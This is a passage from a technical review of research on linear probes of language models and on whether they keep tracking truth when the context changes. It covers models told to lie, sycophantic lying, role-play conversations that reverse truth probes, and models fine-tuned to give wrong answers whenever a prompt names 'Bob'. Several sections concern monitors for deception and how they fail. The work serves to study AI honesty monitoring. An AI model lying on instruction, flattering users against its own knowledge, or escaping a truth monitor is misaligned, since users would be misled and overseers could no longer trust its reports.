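Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) apply similar ideas to a change of task in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They wrote five sentences for each of several tasks, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity, and filled in each sentence with the numbers 1 to 9. They took the resulting 45 hidden states per task from the number's token, about three quarters of the way through the layers of Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained for mathematics.

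Their first measure, subspace overlap, is the share of a second task's variance that lies along the top principal components of one task's hidden states, keeping enough components to explain about 95% of the first task's variance. Most pairs of tasks had an overlap below 0.2. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as naming a number's successor and naming its predecessor, at 0.36 to 0.42.

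The second measure, canonical correlation, finds a weighted sum of one task's components and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across items. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Because each task gets its own weights, applying an invertible affine map to either task's components doesn't change the result. The average was mostly between 0.80 and 0.90, but lower for tasks about odd and even numbers or primes.

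Hu and colleagues conclude that representations of numbers occupy different subspaces in different tasks but keep the same arrangement, and that largely linear maps connect these subspaces. If so, a decoder of numerical size trained on one task might fail on another but could be corrected.

Forty-five items are too few to establish that a linear map exists. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some affine map carries almost any 45 points exactly onto any other 45. Keeping only the main components reduces this problem but does not remove it. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, explain that if the two sets of components together outnumber the samples, some correlations are exactly 1 regardless of the data. With 30 components per task and 45 items, at least 15 of the 30 correlations would be exactly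 1.

With 20 components per task, no correlation has to be 1, but unrelated random data would still give an average squared correlation of 20/44, or a typical correlation of about 0.67. The five sentences for each number are similar, so the 45 items contain less information than 45 independent ones would. The correlations are lower for parity and primes, so the measure can still distinguish between tasks. But without a baseline from shuffled numbers, it is hard to say how much of the 0.80 to 0.90 reflects shared structure.

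Hu and colleagues did use such a baseline for a stricter comparison, which allows only translation, rotation and uniform scaling. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled. This is better evidence for a shared arrangement, because these operations cannot make two different shapes match.

The low overlap is also weaker evidence of separation than it appears. Qwen2.5-Math's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions and 45 items give at most 44 components, so two unrelated subspaces would overlap by about 0.01, far less than 0.2. An overlap of 0.2 could even include the whole direction for numerical size, if that direction carried less than a fifth of the variance. Training a decoder on one task and testing it on another would test the separation directly.

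Other work suggests that the variety of contexts affects how well number decoders work. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a single linear decoder of numerical size in Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 on numbers in fixed prompt formats, even with decimal and scientific notation mixed. On numbers in scientific papers, R² was only 0.51, perhaps because numbers with different roles occupy different subspaces. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that decoders trained on numbers in ordinary text worked better across both ordinary text and artificial arithmetic than decoders trained on the arithmetic.

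### System prompts

A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the user's message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 20 system prompts of five types (minimal, persona, safety, format and subject area) on 17 models, using 100 queries. They asked how much each prompt changes the geometry of the hidden states, and whether a decoder can identify the prompt's type.

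They measured geometry with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of hidden states for the same tokens, here with and without the system prompt. If X and Y are the two sets after subtracting their means, with one row per token, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets have the same shape, and they counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. On average, persona prompts such as "You are a Shakespearean actor" changed 50.3% of layers and format prompts 44.5%. Safety prompts changed only 7.3%, about the same as minimal prompts such as "You are an AI" (4.9%).

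Linear decoders could nevertheless identify the type of prompt at every layer. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 97.8% and never fell below 85%, compared with 21% for chance. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

Both results would follow if a safety prompt mainly translated the hidden states. Translations do not affect CKA, because it subtracts the means first, but they would appear in the difference between the hidden states with and without the prompt, which is what the decoders used. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments show that a translation can change a model's answers, so a CKA near 1 does not establish that the instruction had little effect.

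The accuracy of 97.8% may also overstate how well the decoders recognised types of prompt. The data contained only 19 prompts, each combined with 100 queries. If examples of the same prompt appeared in both the training and test folds, a decoder could have learned a separate shift for each prompt without learning what prompts of one type have in common. Testing on prompts absent from the training data would show whether the decoders had learned these common features.

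Usama and Chang also found that restrictive prompts and the prompt "You have no restrictions" had almost identical CKA profiles across layers, with a correlation of 0.997. They infer that both use the same computational pathways. But by their derivation, the first-order effect of a small change in the hidden states on CKA cancels, so the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change. Even two opposite changes would lower CKA by nearly the same amount.

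CKA can mislead about whether a decoder will transfer. It doesn't change when the hidden states are rotated, though a rotation can reduce a decoder's accuracy to chance, and it falls when the hidden states change in directions the decoder doesn't use. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA reflects how well the best linear decoders for two sets of hidden states agree on average over many tasks, so a particular decoder can still fail when CKA is high. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA did not detect the deletion of principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, until 97% of them were gone. By then, decoder accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%.

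## When the context changes what the model represents as true

A conversation can change which answer a model gives, and a truth decoder may then rank false answers above true ones. The direction may have reversed, as described earlier, or the decoder may still be working and the model may now represent the false answers as true. Lampinen and colleagues studied such reversals in Gemma 3 27B.

### The margin score

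They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct, which made "Yes" correct about half the time. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. Each question therefore supplied one factual and one non-factual answer, regardless of which Gemma would have chosen. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish factual from non-factual answers on generic questions about basic science and about the model's identity.

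To summarise how well the decoder works at a given point in a conversation, they add up its scores as follows:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the decoder's score before it becomes a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. Each term compares two answers to the same question, so the threshold and anything the context adds equally to both scores cancel. Because "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, a fixed difference between the two words also cancels.

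The margin divided by the number of questions is w·u, where u is the concept direction for those questions in that context. A negative margin therefore means that w and u are more than 90 degrees apart, which a shift in the threshold cannot cause. But because the margin is a sum, a few questions with large reversals can make it negative even when many others still have the right sign.

### Opposite day

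The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant agrees, then answers two questions wrongly, for example by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone sharply reduced the margin on held-out questions, and adding the two wrong answers made it negative. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A decoder for ethics reversed in the same way, and both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

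Opposite day is a case of expectation-inverted lying, in which the prompt makes a false answer the expected one. Without such a prompt, the true answer is also the expected one, so the training data could not separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second decoder on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. With equal numbers of each, the expected answer is true only half of the time, so it does not help a decoder predict which answers are true.

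### Two conversations

They then replayed two prepared conversations to Gemma and tested the second decoder at each turn. One conversation, from earlier published work, is about whether the model is conscious, and the other is the role-play about chakras. They asked both generic questions and questions about each conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The answer to that question is debatable, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

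At the start, the margin was positive for both kinds of question. By the end of each conversation it was still positive for the generic questions but negative for those about the subject. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
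| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues picked the layer partly by how well the decoder handled generic questions after these same conversations, which should have favoured a decoder that still works after the conversation. The reversal also doesn't depend much on the layer: it appeared as soon as factuality became reliably decodable, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted in later layers. For negation in Llama, by contrast, decoders reverse in early layers and recover in the middle ones.

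Training on opposite-day examples did not help because opposite day reverses the answer to every question, while the chakras conversation reverses only the answers about chakras. In the terms of the earlier expansion, opposite day involves an interaction between truth and context, and the chakras conversation involves an interaction between truth, context and topic. The generic training questions contain no example of the three-way interaction, so training on them does not penalize a decoder that is sensitive to it. The original decoder, trained without opposite-day examples, behaved much like the one trained with them in both conversations.

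The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Model size may explain this, or the small model may have made less use of the conversation. Qwen3 14B could not serve as a second test because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a decoder without truth labels, had the same problem. It looks for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Of 100 runs, 70 produced decoders that classified generic questions with at least 90% accuracy when there was no conversation. After a long conversation, these decoders often did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's subject, and often on generic questions too.

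### Arguments, corrections and stories

Gemma did not generate either conversation, so the reversal might have occurred because the replies attributed to it were unfamiliar. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma generate the replies. The margins changed in a similar way.

In another test, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma alternated between sides. This is hard to explain as a reassessment of the evidence, since the earlier arguments remain in the transcript as each turn is added.

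One more exchange also partly undid the chakras reversal. In it, the user tells the model that it has been undergoing an evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the reply criticises them. The margin on chakras questions rose substantially, though not enough to become clearly positive. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the decoder's scores don't simply follow the model's answers.

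Stories had much less effect. When Gemma's context included a story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as fiction the user had requested, the margin on questions about it barely changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious shifted the margin more, but still far less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model itself appears to have played the part.

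They also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour. They used a direction at the token before the answer that predicts whether the answer will be "Yes". With no conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after. The chakras result shows that a reversal can affect interventions as well as decoders. It can't show that the factuality direction affects answers, because the steering used a different direction at a different token.

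### When the context should change the answer

Some changes in a decoder's output are correct. If a text begins by saying that December is a summer month in New York, a reader may reasonably assume for the rest of the text that December days there are long. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether decoders respond to context in a logically consistent way.

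One of their datasets consists of school science questions. A prompt might contain a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, a statement that the premise "December is during the winter for New York" is correct or incorrect, and then a statement that the answer "June" is correct or incorrect. They trained decoders on activations at the final full stop, using either prompts with no premise or prompts with a premise stated to be correct. As controls, they replaced the premise with a distractor that did not support the answer, or with strings of random characters.

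These are the results for logistic regression at layer 14 of Llama-2-7B. The first four rows give the average probability that the answer is correct, and the last two compare the size of the change caused by an irrelevant premise with the change caused by the real one.

| | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from premise, premise affirmed | 0.75 | 0.91 |
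| Answer follows from premise, premise denied | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Answer contradicts premise, premise denied | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Answer contradicts premise, premise affirmed | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Relative effect of random characters | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Relative effect of a distractor | 0.85 | 0.56 |

Even the decoder trained without premises responded to them in the right direction, so the signal it decoded depended on context. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a decoder performed better than chance and was unaffected by the premises.

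But random characters moved the same decoder's output nearly as much as a real premise did. The measure ignores direction, so these changes may largely cancel out over many questions and act like extra noise in the scores. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters. Some distractors may have had a bearing on the answer, since the dataset's creators had ranked them as potentially relevant, but random characters could not have.

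The experiment also distinguishes two ways a model could use a premise. If the model follows what the text says about the premise, denying the premise should have the opposite effect to affirming it. If the model instead relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, it should not matter whether the text affirms or denies it. On the science questions, the decoders' outputs were much closer to the first pattern. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, another open model, instruction tuning strengthened this tendency to follow the text.

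Schouten and colleagues then moved Llama-2-13B's hidden states for an affirmed premise towards "false" along the decoder's direction in layers 8 to 14. The decoder's probability for answers that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its probability for answers that contradicted the premise rose. The model must therefore use something along this direction when it processes later sentences. But the probabilities were also read from this direction, so the experiment doesn't establish that the answers the model generates would change.

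They acknowledge that the inconsistencies could be faults in the decoders or in the model. They lean towards the model, because several kinds of decoder showed the inconsistencies and irrelevant text is known to distract language models. But those decoders are all linear and were trained on similar data, so they could share a fault.

### Instructions to lie

Deceptive instructions make the model answer falsely without giving it any reason to change what it represents as true. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts, which described an honest assistant, a neutral assistant, and a dishonest assistant that must label the statement incorrectly.

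On plain statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy dropped from 97.3% under the neutral prompt to 10.3% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's dropped from 98.1% to 15.9%. Mistral-7B, however, was still 92.2% accurate under the deceptive prompt.

Long and colleagues trained separate decoders under each prompt to predict the label the instruction called for, using the hidden state just before the answer. At layer 16 of Llama, Bürger and colleagues' method reached 82.6% under the honest prompt, 85.6% under the neutral prompt and 79.2% under the deceptive prompt. Because a single boundary predicts the required label under all three prompts, Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the facts and changes only its choice of word in later layers.

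That conclusion needs a test they do not report. Under the deceptive prompt, the required label is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the signs of a decoder's weights turns a 79.2% predictor of the label into a 79.2% predictor of the truth. Decoders trained separately on each prompt would therefore score the same whether the truth direction stayed the same or reversed. Applying the honest prompt's decoder to hidden states from the deceptive prompt would distinguish the two cases. The model would have kept its representation of truth if the decoder still ranked true statements higher than false ones, whereas a reversed ranking would mean the decoder was following the answer rather than the truth.

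Their second analysis used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged most around layers 10 to 16, while those under the honest and neutral prompts stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. But these averages combine true and false statements. The same shift in both would produce this result without changing the truth direction, so the averages alone don't justify the word "flip" in the paper's title.

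### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen and colleagues tested transfer between contexts on 96 "quirky" models, made from eight base models and 12 datasets. These models make errors when the prompt names "Bob" but not when it names "Alice". In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's answer, so a decoder trained on them could learn to track either one. They tested the decoder on Bob's prompts, using only the questions on which the two characters disagree. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means the decoder tracks the correct answer, and 0 means it tracks Bob's.

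In middle layers, the decoders mostly followed the truth. The figure of 89% given earlier is the share of a gap in AUROC that the best decoder recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On questions harder than any in the training data, the best decoder had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The floor is the AUROC of a decoder trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Decoders trained on Bob's answers did not start tracking the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts. In later layers, however, decoders sometimes did track the output.

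One explanation, at most a partial one, is that Bob's errors require the model to work out the truth first. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. But Bob doesn't need the truth to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, because he looks only for words such as "not" and "never". The same decoder still recovered 86% of the gap on hard questions in that task, compared with 81% for addition.

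However, decoders may not always recover the truth when a model gives false answers. Fine-tuning taught these models a narrow behavior triggered by a name, whereas in the chakras conversation the model has a series of its own earlier statements to stay consistent with. Recovery also depended on the prompts. When Mallen and colleagues mixed ten or more templates in experiments with Mistral 7B, average recovery on hard questions fell from 63% to 41%, mostly because the unsupervised methods failed.

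### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) later tested directly whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an ether carries light.

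The decoder's scores are on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. The table gives the results for Llama after three kinds of further training. Character training trains the model to adopt a personality described in writing, and emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The last two columns show how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

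| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A system prompt made Llama identify as the character every time, but neither the prompt nor training on answers in character changed the truth scores much. The character's views had some influence, since every method raised the scores of false statements the character would have believed relative to false statements the character would have rejected. But after training on answers in character, the false statements the character would have believed averaged only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements the character would have believed.

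The rows are not exactly comparable because the misaligned models' truth scores come from different claims, mainly ones that deny or praise historical atrocities. The decoder and behavioural results also differ for character training, which made Llama defend false claims at least as often as emergent misalignment did but raised the claims' truth scores less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their decoders may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

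The scores reversed in Gemma's conversations but hardly moved here. A likely reason is that a model playing Darwin is openly playing a role, as in the stories that barely affected Gemma, whereas in the chakras conversation it answers as itself. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model the same claims in both forms. The researchers also read the hidden states in different places, since Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn and Lampinen's team read the assistant's own answers. This is a less likely explanation, because moving the statements to the assistant's turn did not change the results much.

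### Three readings of a reversed decoder

The decoder may always have tracked the expected answer rather than the truth. It may instead have tracked the model's representation of truth, which the conversation then changed. Or possibly the model represents what is true for the role it is playing, and the conversation changed that role. Lampinen and colleagues favour this last explanation.

Their results rule out the simplest form of the first reading. The table shows how a factual answer would score on three candidate features, assuming that a speaker on opposite day still knows the real answer. It also shows the sign of the margin for the decoder trained with opposite-day examples.

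| Situation | Truth | Expected answer | Speaker's view | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | + | + | + | + |
| Opposite day | + | − | + | + (trained to be) |
| After chakras conversation, generic questions | + | + | + | + |
| After chakras conversation, chakras questions | + | − | − | − |

Only the speaker's view matches the margin in every row. But a decoder can mix several features, so the match doesn't prove that a single feature for the speaker's view exists. If the hidden states represent both truth and the speaker's view, a difference-of-means decoder would weight each by its strength. The margin in the last row would then be negative only if the speaker's view were stronger.

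The speaker's view could also be the model's own view, so the table does not distinguish the second reading from the third. The argument between two copies of a model suggests role-play, because the margin followed whichever side was speaking, but each turn also added new arguments for that side. A cleaner test would take one finished transcript and attribute the same answer to each of the two speakers in turn. The score should depend on the speaker if the model represents a role's view, and should be the same for both if the conversation has changed what the model represents as true in general.

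Another test of the subtler form of the first reading would require a decoder trained on questions about many subjects, each asked with and without a conversation that reverses the model's answers. If that decoder worked on a new subject and a new conversation, the hidden states would contain a representation of truth that conversations do not change, and the original decoder would have been using something else. Training on the chakras conversation alone would not distinguish the three readings, because a decoder with its signs reversed would do well there under any of them.

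A third test is whether the model relies on a claim when answering questions that don't mention it, including questions outside the role. It should if it has come to represent the claim as true. Researchers could use the intervention of Schouten and colleagues to move the hidden states of an earlier claim along the decoder's direction, then check whether this changes the model's answers to follow-up questions like those of Sturgeon and colleagues. Lampinen and colleagues could not run this test with their factuality direction, because they read it after the answer was already fixed.

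### What the decoder was supposed to report

The reversal counts as a decoder failure only if the decoder is meant to track facts about the world. That is the right standard for a monitor meant to catch false statements, and the decoder fails it after the chakras conversation under all three readings. The labels used to calculate the margin follow the same standard.

If the decoder is meant to report what the model currently treats as true, it may be working correctly when its scores reverse. After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every question on the subject incorrectly, and the decoder's scores agreed with those answers overall. Adjusting the decoder to keep its margin positive would hide the change in what the model treats as true.

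Some statements can be judged true or false only in context. Schouten and colleagues also used descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see, such as "The children are wet." Whether this is true depends on the information the prompt gives about the picture, so a decoder whose output never changed with the context would be wrong about half the time.

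## Which contexts are similar enough to share a decoder

Two contexts can share a decoder if the transfer gap between them is small. The gap seems to depend more on what the model is doing with the text at the point where the researcher reads the hidden state than on how similar the wording is. Rewording the parity prompt was enough to cut the correlation of Zhang and colleagues' decoder by more than half, but a large change in wording, to an academic tone, did not harm Devbunova's evaluation decoder.

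### Bare statements and instructions to judge them

Poulis and colleagues compared five prompt templates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training a separate decoder for each combination of template, layer and task. One template contains only the statement. The other four put a question before the statement and "Answer:" after it. One of these asks "Is the following correct?", one asks for TRUE or FALSE, and two ask whether the model is able to evaluate the statement, with one of the two worded for arithmetic. The tasks were factual retrieval (plain, negated and paired statements about cities), counting how many cities in a list belong to a given country, and checking equations with one to three operations.

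The decoders for the four templates with questions were closely aligned with one another despite their different wording, but not with the decoders for bare statements. The cosine similarity between the decoders for the bare template and for "Is the following correct?" was low for every task in the early and middle layers, and the decoders were almost perpendicular on factual retrieval. The similarity rose in the last layers on counting and arithmetic.

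This could be an effect of the instruction or of where the decoder reads the hidden state, because the instructed templates move that point from the end of the statement to the end of "Answer:". Several controls help separate the two effects. The table shows how closely the decoder for each combination aligns with the one for bare statements.

| | Read at the end of the statement | Read after "Answer:" |
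|---|---|---|
| No instruction to judge | (the bare statement itself) | low in most layers |
| Instruction to judge | closely aligned | lower still, and almost perpendicular on factual retrieval |

In the top right cell, the statement follows either a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright.") or a request to read the statement. Adding "Answer:" therefore rotates the decoder a long way even without an instruction to judge the statement, while the instruction without "Answer:" hardly rotates it. As noted earlier, changing the full stop to a colon makes little difference. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the instruction alone is not enough to produce the effect. The reading position may account for much of it. The shared ending might also explain why the four instructed templates agree so well. Testing this would require comparing their decoders with those from the meaningless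 sentence plus "Answer:", but the only reported comparison for that control is with bare statements.

An instruction to judge correctness can itself improve transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a decoder trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual retrieval tasks with bare statements, and 1.0 with general instructions to judge correctness. For two-operation equations, transfer was weak with bare statements and reached 0.96 with those instructions. Controls without an instruction to judge gave results similar to bare statements, and the instruction worded for arithmetic helped less than the general ones. So asking the model to judge correctness seems to make activations from different tasks more alike at the point where it must answer. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from counting to retrieval, so the tasks that benefit depend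 on the model.

Poulis and colleagues also applied the decoders trained on bare statements directly to hidden states from the prompt "Is the following correct?". On arithmetic, AUROC fell but did not collapse. The largest fall was for one-operation equations at layer 12, where AUROC had been only about 0.65, already close to chance. On plain and negated statements, AUROC fell sharply in some layers but not in others. On the counting tasks, the fall was large throughout.

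These falls don't follow the cosines. In the last layers, the counting decoders were more similar to each other than the retrieval decoders were, but they transferred worse. One reason is that transfer also depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their scatter, as the error formula implies, and true and false retrieval statements are very far apart. Another is that each fall is the difference between one decoder's scores in two contexts, so it includes any loss of information in the second. With an instruction, truth became readable at a later layer for some tasks, most of all for counting in lists of two cities. For those tasks, a new decoder trained with the instruction might also have done poorly at the same layer.

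### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* keeps the template mostly fixed and changes what makes a statement true or honest. Its main experiments use layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and average the hidden states over the assistant's reply. Five datasets cover different kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts within a story) and ethical. In the first four, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with a true or false statement. In the ethical dataset, the user describes an action and the assistant says whether it is wrong.

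Two more datasets contain lies. In the sycophancy dataset, the user claims expertise and proposes an answer to a multiple-choice science question. The reply counts as a lie if the model abandons the answer it gave when the user suggested none, and as honest if the user proposed that same answer. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The paper counts a true statement as the lie because the user expects a false one.

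| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | The same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Decoders transferred well among all five kinds of truth, although the subject matter ranged from geometry to *The Lord of the Rings*. They failed on both kinds of lie, even though a single decoder trained on all the datasets did well on each.

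The 0.28 depends on how the paper labels the data, because the expectation-inverted decoder learns to give false statements the higher score. If the labels had followed literal truth instead, its weights would have the opposite signs and its AUROC on the kinds of truth would be 0.72, which is moderately good transfer. In the other direction, swapping the labels turns 0.55 into 0.45, which is still close to chance. On the original labels, a decoder that tracked only literal truth would have scored near 0 and one that tracked only the expected answer would have scored near 1, but the decoders trained on ordinary facts scored near neither value.

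The failure on sycophancy also has more than one possible cause. Whether "The best answer is (D)" is true depends on a hard science question, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth decoders work less well when a statement takes several steps to check. But difficulty cannot fully explain the failure, because transfer was better in base models. Decoders trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional datasets had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, in the chat versions.

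The paper suggests that further training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The first claim is better supported than the second. Two Qwen models showed the same difference in alignment, but only when the logistic regression penalized large weights more strongly. Testing the second claim would require changing the geometry and measuring sycophancy, because training could make a model more sycophantic for other reasons and change the geometry as a side effect.

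### A cosine that follows the data

The plain cosine between two datasets' decoders was near zero for most pairs in that study, whether or not the decoders transferred. The hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but the data vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions. A decoder's weights in the other directions barely affect its scores but count fully in the cosine.

The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the target data vary along it:

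cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A is the decoder trained in the source context, w_B is a decoder trained in the target context, and Σ is the covariance of all the target's hidden states, true and false together.

Suppose the first of two coordinates encodes truth, averaging +2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so its total variance is 5. The second coordinate is noise with a variance of 0.01. Decoders with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. But their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.96, and each separates true from false sentences with an AUROC of 0.997.

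The Mahalanobis cosine has a nearly linear relationship with AUROC, with the R² of 0.98 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, including some with very heavy tails, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain one. Ying and colleagues later found an R² above 0.93 for the Mahalanobis cosine across 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, in three models and at several layers. The plain cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06.

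The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two decoders' scores on the target data. The decoders score a target sentence h as w_A·h and w_B·h. The numerator, w_AᵀΣw_B, is the covariance of these scores over the target data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

If w_B is Fisher's discriminant, we can go one step further. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹u, where u is the target's concept direction, so the covariance w_AᵀΣw_B is proportional to w_A·u, the distance between the classes along the source decoder. It follows that

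cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (correlation of A's score with the label) / (correlation of B's score with the label)

The denominator of this fraction is the same for every source decoder, so only the numerator affects their ranking, and it measures how well A's decoder performs on the target data. With two equally large classes and Gaussian scores, let z be half the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. The score's correlation with the label is then z/√(1 + z²), and AUROC is Φ(√2·z). If B's own decoder has z = 2, which gives an accuracy of 97.7%, the two measures compare as follows.

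| z of A's decoder in B | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.921 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.760 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.79 | 0.079 |

AUROC stays within 0.03 of ½ + ½cos_Σ throughout. Both quantities are S-shaped functions of z, and Ying and colleagues say their relationship is nearly linear because the curves cancel. They say it fails if the classes are unequal in size, if even the best decoder separates the target's classes poorly, if w_B is a difference of means, or if Σ leaves out the variation between the classes. A poorly separated target changes the slope, so if B's own decoder has z = 0.5, a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.760.

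Despite the R² of 0.98, the Mahalanobis cosine cannot forecast transfer to a context without labels. Computing it requires w_B, and training w_B requires labelled examples from the target context. Anyone with those examples can test the old decoder on them directly. The measure does help explain a result, because it shows that two decoders with very different weights may read the same thing.

The correlation between the scores of two decoders trained in other contexts can be computed without target labels, and a low value is a warning. If both decoders have z of at least 2 in the target context and the classes are equally large, their scores there must have a correlation of at least 0.6. If the correlation is lower, at least one decoder has z below 2. A high correlation is less conclusive, since both decoders may depend on the same cue.

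### A hidden word under several prompts

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports decoders that transferred between quite different prompts. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to play a word game in which each copy had to avoid saying its secret word, one of five such as "leaf" or "moon". Some copies gave helpful clues and others refused to reveal anything. The training data were either all from the game or half ordinary chat. The prompts asked for a hint, tried to extract the word, or told the model to think about the word silently. In a fourth condition, the researchers supplied a neutral reply such as "I understand."

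Researchers trained linear decoders to identify the word from hidden states averaged over the reply. They used one type of fine-tuning and one type of prompt for training, then tested the decoders on every other combination. They describe the transfer as strong at all four layers they tried, from layer 4 to layer 33.

The decoders may have detected the fine-tuned copy rather than the word. Within one type of fine-tuning, each word belongs to exactly one copy, so a decoder could identify the word from anything distinctive about that copy. This is plausible because decoders trained and tested on unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" also identified the word with over 98% accuracy. Transfer between types of fine-tuning is better evidence that decoders detect the word itself, because they are tested on copies they were not trained on. But copies with the same word also shared training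 examples, which might leave a common trace unrelated to how the model uses the word.

### Stimuli and rules in the switching task

In Zeng and Wang's text version of the monkeys' task, the stimuli are four made-up words and the answers are "left" and "right". When the rules switch, all four correct answers reverse. A model that has inferred that there are two sets of rules can switch all its answers after a single error, while one that has only memorised word-answer pairs has to relearn each pair. The researchers sorted sessions by whether accuracy was above chance on the trial just after the first error.

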